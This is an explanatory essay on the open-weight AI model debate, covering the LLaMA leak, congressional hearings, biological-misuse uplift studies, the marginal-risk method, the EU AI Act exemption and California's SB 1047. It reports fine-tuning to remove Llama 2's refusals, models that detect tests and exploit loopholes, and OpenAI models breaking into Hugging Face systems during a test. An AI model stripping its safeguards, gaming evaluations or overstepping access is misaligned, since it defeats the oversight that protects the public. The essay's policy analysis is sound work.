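James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, made a similar complaint in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). He pointed out that people who download the weights still cannot see what the developer trained the model on. "That's not an open model," he said. "That's open distribution." Stanford wants developers to release the code, the tools and either the training data or a thorough account of it that outsiders can audit. Accepting an account in place of the data puts Stanford closer to the OSI than to the Free Software Foundation.

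Landay argues that researchers need this material to audit how fairly a model represents different groups or to trace how its training data shapes its cultural assumptions. Safety researchers could also use it to find out where a dangerous ability came from. But published data and training code also help others build an equivalent model, and the estimates about GPT-3 suggest that small teams benefit most. The fullest kind of openness would therefore give safety researchers the most to study, but would also make a dangerous model easiest to reproduce.

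## Meta's Llama models and the dispute over their risks, 2023–2024

In 2023 Meta released two generations of its Llama language model, and the argument over open weights spread from blogs and research groups to the US Senate and the street outside Meta's San Francisco office. Much of the argument was about a forecast that language models would soon help people without specialist training to make biological weapons. Researchers began to test this late in the year. Their first experiments were small and used models that are now far out of date, so the results are weak evidence about the danger today.

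### A leak and a letter from two senators

Meta announced its first Llama model, then spelled LLaMA, in February 2023. The largest version had 65 billion weights. Meta let approved researchers download the weights under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted the files on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Copies soon spread through AI forums. The cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish called sharing the models "a terrible idea" and wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," in a post quoted in The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023).

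The leak exposed a weakness in giving weights only to vetted researchers, as Rowan Zellers's team had done with its fake-news model in 2019. Every approved applicant received a complete copy, so Meta's control of LLaMA depended on the least careful of them. A company can avoid this problem by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting researchers work with the model there, though it still has to guard against theft.

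Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology. In June 2023 they wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the release of LLaMA (U.S. Senate, 2023). They acknowledged that outsiders with access to a full model can find its weaknesses and help fix them, and that without open models a few companies might dominate the field. But they thought Meta had released LLaMA with "seemingly minimal protections" and apparently without any meaningful assessment of the risk. They asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's servers, and when it would decide not to make a model public at all.

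The senators' examples of harm were fairly weak. ChatGPT had refused to write a note from someone posing as a person's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it, but a fraudster can write such a note unaided in a few minutes. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Stanford researchers had built a chatbot on it and soon taken it down because it gave false and troubling answers. The senators also acknowledged that people had used ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware and fraud. Their stronger argument was that OpenAI could adjust ChatGPT after each abuse, while Meta could not do the same for LLaMA.

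Some open-source advocates told VentureBeat, for its article *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat to open-source*, that the letter threatened their community while Congress was prioritizing AI regulation. Three weeks before the letter, Sam Altman had told the same subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new AI regulator.

### Llama 2 and the July hearing

On 18 July Meta released its next model, Llama 2, which was easier to get than its predecessor. Anyone could download it and most businesses could use it, under the licence that the Open Source Initiative refused to call open source. *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) contrasted the release with OpenAI's approach, as OpenAI had moved away from openness, saying it was "just not wise". Meta published a base model, trained only to predict text, and a chat version trained further to refuse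 harmful requests.

A week later the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and from two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei discussed the risks of AI in general in his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), but was especially concerned about biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could help people misuse biology. He reported that some steps towards a biological attack required knowledge that was not on Google or in textbooks, and that current models could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from these models, he saw a substantial risk that within two to three years models would fill in all the missing pieces if developers did not put safeguards in place.

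Open models had a small part in the written testimony. Amodei listed them as one of three ways for a bad actor to get round a careful company, along with building an AI from scratch and stealing one. He wanted every new model to pass safety tests before release, including Anthropic's own. (He still favoured testing in 2026, when he rejected a ban on open-weight models, as Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic’s Amodei rejects open model ban, calls for testing*, reported.)

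When Blumenthal asked about open source at the end of the hearing, Amodei called the risks of the open models released so far "relatively limited" and was not sure that he objected to them (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He was worried about larger future models, which their makers would be unable to recall. He also thought "open source" was the wrong name for what Meta was doing, because the term usually referred to small developers who revised their work quickly, whereas Meta was a huge company releasing a model that might cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

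Bengio agreed, although he had been "a staunch advocate of open source" throughout his career. He said only a tiny minority of published code could be dangerous, and wanted the government to define a dangerous system and have future releases checked against that definition. He repeated a question from Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, about whether people would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. Russell compared Meta to a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label telling customers not to use too much in one place. He thought the company should bear some of the liability if someone then built a bomb. Russell's comparison is better than Hinton's because uranium, like a language model, has peaceful uses, while a bomb has hardly any.

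Outsiders could not easily assess Anthropic's study, because Amodei described it "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. A full account might have been hazardous, but without one the public had to trust a company that sold access to a closed model. The extrapolation was also uncertain, since someone with correct instructions may still be unable to carry them out.

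Hawley had criticised Meta for losing control of its model, but in his opening remarks he also warned of a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI, which he called "the true nightmare". Open-source advocates cited the same fear that autumn when they argued against regulation.

### The protest at Meta's office

On 29 September 2023, protesters gathered outside Meta's San Francisco office to demand that it stop publishing model weights, a practice they called "irreversible proliferation". The organiser, Holly Elmore, complained that Meta planned to keep publishing weights when other leading AI companies did not, according to insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023).

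Elmore had announced the event on the forum LessWrong, in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*, and some readers there disagreed with the choice of target. One argued that because Meta's models were behind the best closed ones, sharing them might help safety researchers and keep one leader from getting far ahead, at fairly little risk. Another thought that most people saw giving a model away as virtuous, so protesting against it would make companies that built more advanced models in private look better. Elmore replied that the broader public favoured slowing and regulating AI, and that the greatest concern was a policy of continuing to publish weights as models became more powerful.

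Elmore had written that anyone could remove the safety measures from Meta's models. A third reader pointed out that Meta had also published the base model, which had none. Elmore had not known this and agreed to change the wording where possible. If anything, the correction made Meta's position worse, because a person who wanted an unrestricted model did not need to fine-tune one.

Elmore later wrote in the discussion that the case against open weights had been harder to get across than expected and took a lot of explaining even to well-informed listeners. Elmore thought a call to pause AI development could unite people with different worries, and planned to concentrate on that.

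### Two statements before the Bletchley summit

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and other institutions made the fullest version of the safety argument the same autumn. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) considered models that perform many intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses.) They conceded that open-sourcing had so far brought large net benefits to software and AI, and that current models were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. But they expected some future models to be so dangerous that they should not be released, "at least not initially".

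They reached this conclusion mainly by asking whether openness helps attackers or defenders more. They thought it usually helps defenders with ordinary software, but gave several reasons to expect the reverse with highly capable models. An attacker who has the weights can disable the safeguards or add dangerous abilities by fine-tuning, and can study the model for weaknesses that would be hard to find from outside. Defenders need a lot of time and money to investigate a flaw, and often have no straightforward repair. Even if they find one, they cannot make other people install it, and someone who wants to exploit the flaw has good reason to keep the old version.

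Seger and colleagues also thought that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways. A laboratory could give auditors and academics deeper access than ordinary customers, release a model in stages, or let the public take part in decisions about it. They admitted that each alternative had shortcomings. One is that a company can withdraw an outside researcher's special access if the results embarrass it, whereas a researcher who has downloaded a model can publish such results without losing it. Seger and colleagues wanted governments to enforce safe practices where the stakes were high enough, through measures such as liability, licensing or fines.

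The open-source side answered such proposals in the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit, which began at Bletchley Park on 1 November. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* conceded that people could abuse open models, but said the same of proprietary technology. Its signatories called the idea that only tight private control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They described openness as "an antidote, not a poison" for the safety and security of AI, because they expected public access and scrutiny to make AI safer. They also expected hasty regulation to concentrate power.

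More than 1,800 people eventually signed. They included Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales, the heads of Creative Commons and the Open Source Initiative, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had also given Seger and colleagues comments on their paper. Some signatories had a commercial interest, including executives of the French company Mistral, which published its own models, and two senior Meta researchers.

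Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the argument about power most forcefully. In late October he told Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, that if such campaigns succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI", an outcome he thought both of them would consider a catastrophe. He expected AI systems to become the store of all human knowledge and culture, and feared for democracy if only a few firms could decide what those systems told people. He accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect their own position.

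In Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), Mark Surman argued that smaller companies could compete only if the basic components of AI were widely available, as those of the web had been in its early days. He also pointed out that openness had already helped people catch critical bugs, but his example was a flaw in the software on AI servers. Seger and colleagues were worried about model weights, which nobody can yet inspect or repair the way programmers read and patch software.

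LeCun was right that closed models give a few companies a great deal of influence over what AI will say and do, but it is less certain how far open weights would change this. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, agreed that people who can modify a model are free to set their own limits on its behaviour. But they estimated that the computing for the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and doubted that open models would reduce concentration among the companies that make chips and supply computing power. On that view, many people could decide how to use Llama 2, but Meta still decided whether to make another model.

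### Experiments on biological misuse

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon that tested the biological threat from Llama 2. Participants pretended to want a pandemic virus and typed openly malicious questions into two versions of the model side by side. One was the ordinary version, labelled "Base", and the other was a "Spicy" version that someone had fine-tuned to remove its restrictions. The ordinary version usually refused, while the modified one gave some participants nearly all the key information they were looking for.

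Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons. They had good evidence that fine-tuning could undo Llama 2's refusals, but one exercise with one model could not show that every future safeguard would fail.

The LessWrong writer 1a3orn raised a more basic objection in *Propaganda or Science*, published that November. The researchers had not asked a comparable group to look for the same information with an ordinary search engine, so nobody could tell whether the model had helped the participants or had only repeated what they could have found anyway. Kapoor and colleagues made the same criticism, and added that the study did not consider how existing controls on buying laboratory materials might stop someone who already had the information.

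Two studies published in January 2024 did include such a comparison. In one, Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute, recruited 12 teams of three people to play attackers. Each team planned an attack in one of four invented scenarios, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it over seven weeks. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others also had a language model. Experts then judged how workable the plans were. Mouton's group found no statistically significant difference in workability between plans made with a model and those made without one.

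With only four teams in each group, the RAND researchers could have detected only a very large effect. None of the plans was workable, so the study was also a weak test of whether a model could make a nearly workable plan work.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The experts with GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and their answers were scored for accuracy on a ten-point scale. On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

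Kapoor and colleagues cited both studies as finding that language models did not significantly increase access to the relevant information. This is accurate, but it does not mean that the models gave no help. With about 25 people in each of OpenAI's groups, its study could easily have missed a modest real benefit. Neither study was designed to test the effects of openness. OpenAI used a closed model, and RAND did not name the models it used. The studies are relevant to open weights because developers of open models were likely to match GPT-4 before long.

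Kapoor and colleagues also noted that laboratory skill, equipment and materials may be harder for would-be attackers to get than information, and that a lack of information may not be what stops most of them.

Later trials have produced stronger and more varied results. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that people who used its model Claude Opus 4 to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. The groups were small and Anthropic ran the trial itself, but the company could no longer rule out a serious risk and released the model with stricter safeguards. The result came within the two to three years that Amodei had forecast, though a better written plan falls well short of the large-scale attacks he warned about.

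*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the most realistic trial, which took place in a laboratory that summer. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone. About 5% of those with models completed the main set of laboratory tasks, against about 7% of those without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the researchers could not exclude a moderate benefit. The effect was much clearer on computer-based biology questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without.

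By 2025, models gave people far more help with written biology tasks than the RAND and OpenAI studies had detected, but the benefit in hands-on work was still small or uncertain. These newer results are also becoming outdated, because developers have released considerably stronger models since the summer of 2025. The null results of early 2024 should therefore give little reassurance about a model that someone downloads today.

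### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues asked why studies of open models disagreed so much. They concluded that researchers had been answering different parts of the question of how much risk an open model adds to what people can already do with the internet, other software or a closed model. They used a method from computer security to divide this question into six steps. The table applies the steps to one of their examples, making fake sexual images of real people without their consent.

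| Step | What the analyst must establish | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would cause the harm, and how | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models | People have long used Photoshop, and one bot on the messaging app Telegram produced more than 100,000 such images |
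| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Social media platforms can remove images, and a nonprofit coordinates removal across several of them |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | Users can fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and it is then much easier for non-experts to use than Photoshop |
| 5. New defences | How easily society could respond | Nobody can withdraw the models, which run on a laptop or phone, but platforms can act against specially adapted versions and the images themselves |
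| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions could prove wrong | Abusers may move to anonymous or encrypted services, and laws may have little effect there |

They found a considerable marginal risk in this case, with documented victims and no easy defence. They found little marginal risk in using AI to find flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and repair the flaws first. When they showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 a piece of faulty code, both identified the problem, so the open model added little to what the closed one already offered. This conclusion depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on more capable models not greatly changing the balance between attackers and defenders. It applied to the models of early 2024 and should not be extended to those of 2026.

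Kapoor and colleagues then used the six steps to assess seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. Only one, on child sexual abuse material, covered every step. Gopal and colleagues had described their threat clearly but had not estimated how likely such an attack was without open models. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study could still be right, but that it did not show on its own that open models had increased the risk.

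They also wrote that their method does not weigh a model's risks against its benefits or cover dangers that nobody has yet thought of. In a footnote, they excluded scenarios in which an AI takes over, so the method is of little use to someone whose main fear is loss of control.

Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that published or hosted open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. That is a reason to check their judgements, but their method doesn't favour either side. They worked through two cases in full, and concluded that one raised a serious concern and the other was reassuring.

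### Does the comparison look backward?

Safety researchers have a good reply to arguments from marginal risk. Analysts compare a model with the tools available when it is released, but its weights remain available permanently. Other people may later fine-tune the model, connect it to better software or find a use that nobody tested. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get, but argues that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm will follow. It gives the example of DeepSeek's R1. If users can still bypass such a model's safeguards, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and later fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards further.

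Tests before release have also become less reliable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that the most advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. An evaluator might then underestimate a model's abilities before release, the last point at which the developer can decide to keep it private.

Another difficulty is that small increases in capability add up. OpenAI's staff justified releasing the full GPT-2 partly by noting that readers found its text only slightly more credible than that of the version already public. If every developer reasons this way, each can release an open model slightly more capable than the last, and nobody has to justify the total increase. An analyst can avoid this by also comparing a model with the tools of several years earlier, but few developers have a reason to choose a comparison that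 makes their release look riskier.

This criticism applies more to how people use the method than to what Kapoor and colleagues wrote. They asked analysts to state their assumptions about future progress, and expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. They had a reason to distrust forecasts, since anyone allowed to cite any imaginable future use can argue for withholding almost any model. But they wanted governments to consider further measures only after researchers had shown a significant marginal risk, whereas Seger and colleagues wanted a thorough assessment before release. This is mostly a difference in timing for a closed model, but the developer of an open model cannot recall the weights if evidence of risk emerges after release, although that evidence can still help society strengthen its defences.

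*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes a compromise in which an open model is scrutinized according to how it compares with the best closed models. A model that surpassed them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. This would spare small developers most of the cost, but it works only if closed models are a safe standard of comparison. An open model slightly less capable than the best closed one could still be dangerous, because its developer can't watch for misuse and block it as a closed model's developer can.

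### The Commerce Department's advice

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the Bletchley summit, required the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public for comments. In a joint letter, Mozilla, the Center for Democracy and Technology and others urged the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" over any rules on publishing open models (Mozilla, 2024).

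In its July 2024 report, the NTIA adopted the idea of marginal risk and advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time. It judged the evidence too thin to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be, and it did not conclude that open models were safe. It recommended that the government build its own expertise, collect evidence about the most capable open models, and evaluate that evidence against indicators of danger. If the risks grew, officials could then act, possibly by restricting access to some models.

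Open-source advocates got the result they had asked for, and safety researchers got official recognition that this result might have to change. The plan was weak because it depended on continued government monitoring. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, six months after the report appeared. Meta, whose releases had done much to start the dispute, later changed course as well. In 2026 it released Muse Spark, its first new model after Llama 4, and Willison noted on his blog, in *118 posts tagged “facebook”*, that Meta did not publish the weights.

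## The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union legislated while the US Commerce Department was still advising the US government to wait. The EU AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, exempts the developers of most open models from some documentation requirements. The exemption does not cover models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Open-source groups, safety campaigners and AI companies all lobbied over this rule, which took more than two years to negotiate.

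### From risky uses to powerful models

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021 without a special rule for open source. The draft regulated uses of AI, so it hardly needed one. A company selling software to sort job applicants would have had to meet strict requirements, but someone who published a model would have had no duties unless the model became part of a high-risk product like that one.

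This left a gap, because a general-purpose model is not built for one particular use. A start-up could build a recruitment tool on a large company's model and bear all the legal responsibility for faults it could not see or fix. The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the open letter calling for a six-month pause, had urged the EU since 2021 to cover general-purpose systems. It argued that their developers were best placed to find a flaw before it spread to many products. Large American technology companies replied that responsibility should rest with whoever chose a risky use.

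The member governments moved towards the institute's view during 2022. In December, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they agreed a position that would apply many of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, including open-source ones. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had warned in August that legal liability would discourage open-source developers and leave the largest companies with more control over AI.

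In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its own text, which generally exempted open-source components but did not exempt "foundation models", the part of the field where open developers had the most to lose.

### What the open-source coalition asked for

The following month, GitHub (the code-sharing site owned by Microsoft), Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, the dataset publisher LAION and the think tank Open Future responded to the Parliament with *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. The main worry, which GitHub described in its own post, *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, was that the law might treat unfinished projects like commercial products.

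The coalition did not ask for a complete exemption. It accepted that every foundation model on the market should come with documentation, a risk assessment and some control over the quality of its data. Its complaint was about duties that assumed a company with a product and a legal department:

- A quality management system needs a final product to set standards for, and staff who know the law.
- Only the owner of a computing cluster can measure a model's energy use accurately, and volunteers usually borrow their computers.
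- Someone would have to keep the documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI had no legal existence for almost three years.
- Independent auditors are expensive, and outsiders can examine an open model anyway.

The complaint about auditors is the weakest of these. Publishing a model lets experts examine it but does not require anyone to, and an audit after publication comes too late to stop a dangerous release.

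The paper's best example of outside scrutiny was Lensa, an app that turned people's photographs into flattering portraits and tended to sexualise women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a dataset that LAION had published. Because the dataset was public, a reporter could search it and find images that contributed to this tendency. This is good evidence that openness helps people investigate bias, but it is less relevant to biological weapons or loss of control, which the coalition did not discuss.

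EleutherAI and its partners proposed two levels of regulation. All foundation models would meet basic requirements, and heavier requirements would apply only to models that companies deployed commercially or that passed some threshold. A new AI Office would set and review the threshold. The coalition also wanted to let developers test unfinished systems with the public through online demonstrations.

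### France, Germany and Mistral

A more radical objection nearly removed the rules for models altogether. In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would have to publish descriptions of their models but would face no penalties at first. The three governments wanted the law to regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology.

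France had a national champion to protect in Mistral, which was founded in Paris that spring and had released a well-regarded open-weight model in September. Mistral's adviser Cédric O was a former French digital minister, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the Act should remain a law about product safety. Germany had a smaller developer, Aleph Alpha. The Future of Life Institute campaigned against the proposal, which would have exempted the companies that knew the most about the technology from binding duties.

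The French and German position overlapped with the coalition's, but it would have eased the rules for closed models as well as open ones, and the coalition had accepted binding requirements that the three governments wanted to avoid. In February 2024, after negotiators had settled the text but before Parliament's final vote, Mistral released its most capable model, Mistral Large, without publishing its weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of Parliament felt misled. Mistral continued to publish the weights of other models, but the episode showed that legislators could not rely on a company's current openness to predict whether its next model would be open.

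### The final rule

Negotiators agreed in December 2023 on binding duties for all general-purpose models, with an exemption for open ones. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It is then exempt from preparing technical documentation for regulators and from supplying information to companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there.

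Every developer must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. According to Recital 104, part of the Act's official explanation, these duties remain because releasing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about its training data. Critics had already made the same complaint about "open" models released without their data.

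The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold may argue that it is an exception and does not pose systemic risk, but cannot use its open-source licence as grounds.

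Two models show the difference. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token (a word or piece of a word). OLMo 2 13B, released under an Apache licence by the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, has 13 billion weights and was trained on about 5 trillion tokens, which took about 4 × 10²³ operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Both came out before the duties began in August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply, but the table shows what the law requires of models like them.

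| Duty | OLMo 2 13B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Information for companies building on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy | Required | Required |
| Public summary of training content | Required | Required |
| Notice to the Commission that the model has passed the threshold | Does not apply | Required |
| Adversarial testing, and steps to reduce systemic risks | Does not apply | Required |
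| Reports of serious incidents | Does not apply | Required |
| Protection against theft and hacking | Does not apply | Required |

The duties in the last three rows, listed in a chart by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *The EU AI Act Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), suit a closed model better than an open one. Meta could test Llama thoroughly before release, but it has no reliable way to learn of an incident on someone else's computer. According to Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), OpenAI reported to the EU's AI Office after its own models broke into part of Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026. The drafters saw part of this difficulty, and another recital stresses early notice for models that developers plan to release openly, because compliance may be harder to arrange after release.

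The threshold also misses some capable models. DeepSeek's R1 was close to the frontier when it came out, but it uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Its main training run, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. R1 also has a standard open-source licence, so it would keep the exemption unless the Commission designated it. *Article 51, EU AI Act* lets the Commission change the threshold as training becomes more efficient but sets no timetable for doing so. Any compute threshold can miss capable models in this way, including the one in California's law.

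### What counts as open

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, images or video. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* describes this test as indicative. Training EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B took a little over half that threshold. A similar volunteer project would now probably have no duties as a model developer, which addresses much of what the coalition feared in 2023.

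The guidelines are stricter about licences. A model does not qualify if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts companies above a certain number of users. Llama's licence therefore disqualifies even the smaller Llama models. Developers generally cannot charge for the model either. The guidelines appear to allow narrow, proportionate restrictions meant to protect public safety or fundamental rights, but it is unclear whether BLOOM's long list of banned uses would qualify. Their data requirements are weaker than those in the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, so a model can qualify for the exemption without meeting that definition.

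The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that people who modify a model take on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases. The guidelines suggest setting the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original model. This protects the thousands of people who adapt open models for a language or a profession. But stripping out a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that computing, so someone who does it acquires no duties under these rules, while the original developer keeps duties it can no longer fully carry out.

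A voluntary code of practice, also published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Its chapter on safety applies only to models with systemic risk and covers biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that, for open models, the code concentrates on safeguards before release and on warning the people who will build on the models. Developers who sign must protect a model's weights from theft until they publish them, unless someone has already published the weights of a more capable model. This exception is sensible for any one model, since a thief would gain little, but it means that each open release lowers the security expected for all less capable models.

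Mistral signed the code, while Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing was voluntary, but Meta still had to comply with the Act.

### Which side got what

The open-source coalition got much of what it wanted. Legislators adopted its central idea of light duties for most models and heavier ones above a threshold, and they created the AI Office it had supported. They also exempted complete AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone markets them for a high-risk or prohibited use or they fall under the rules on labelling. The coalition lost on public demonstrations, since the Act's research exemption still excludes testing in real-world conditions.

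Safety campaigners won the more important point of principle. France and Germany did not get the voluntary rules they wanted, and an open licence does not exempt the most powerful models from safety tests. But the Act lets developers release a model without the Commission's approval and judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Özcan and colleagues want stricter rules, under which developers would release the weights of advanced models only after credible evidence that they can manage the risks.

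Meta and other companies with custom licences gained least from the exemption. The Free Software Foundation and the Open Source Initiative could not stop Meta from calling Llama open source, but the European Commission can deny Meta the exemption's legal benefits.

### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also require a developer to withdraw a model, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Existing copies of an open-weight model would stay in use after a withdrawal.

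The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff that summer, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. By October the Commission was being criticised for the pace and resourcing of enforcement, as covered in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

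Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but left the open-source exemption for models unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mostly delays the rules for high-risk systems, but it also adds a ban that affects open image generators because it has no exception for free licences. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban also covers any system that foreseeably produces such images "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards.

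Researchers had found that the marginal risk from open models was clearest for this harm. The amendment's explanatory text allows regulators to consider a system's release strategy, including whether it is open-source, when deciding what corrections to expect after misuse. It leaves unclear whether removing a safety filter counts as a significant modification. If removal does not count, a developer who publishes an image generator will need safeguards that are harder to remove.

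## California's SB 1047 and the law that followed it

The EU Act lets developers of powerful models judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable. SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have let the state sue developers whose careless judgment caused harm, whether or not the model's weights were public. The bill divided open-source advocates and safety researchers more sharply than any other proposal that year. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which left out the duties that open-source developers had objected to most.

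### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing. California's threshold for operations was ten times the EU's. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released that July, had used a little over a third of California's threshold. The bill would not have covered any open model then available, but it might have covered Llama 3.1's successor.

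Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test whether the model, or a modified version of it, could cause a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

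After training, the developer had to run the tests and keep detailed records. It could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. From 2026 it would also have to hire an outside auditor every year.

The bill adopted a version of marginal risk by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but the exclusion was narrow. Writing on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that it would not cover a model that pieced together a bioweapon from obscure virology papers, because only a specialist could do that unaided.

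The state's attorney general could sue over a violation that caused death, injury or damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, on top of any damages. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, that would be $20 million. Courts could also order a developer to stop before any harm had occurred.

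### The "kill switch"

Open-source developers objected first to the shutdown requirement, because they cannot shut down copies of a model on other people's computers. In June 2024 the start-up investor Y Combinator called the requirement a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to GZERO Media.

The bill's text at that time gave them some reason to worry. It required the developer to be able to stop every copy and derivative of a model on its own machines and on those of anyone who ran a large computing cluster. The bill made an exception for models under public licences, but the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exception was needlessly hard to interpret.

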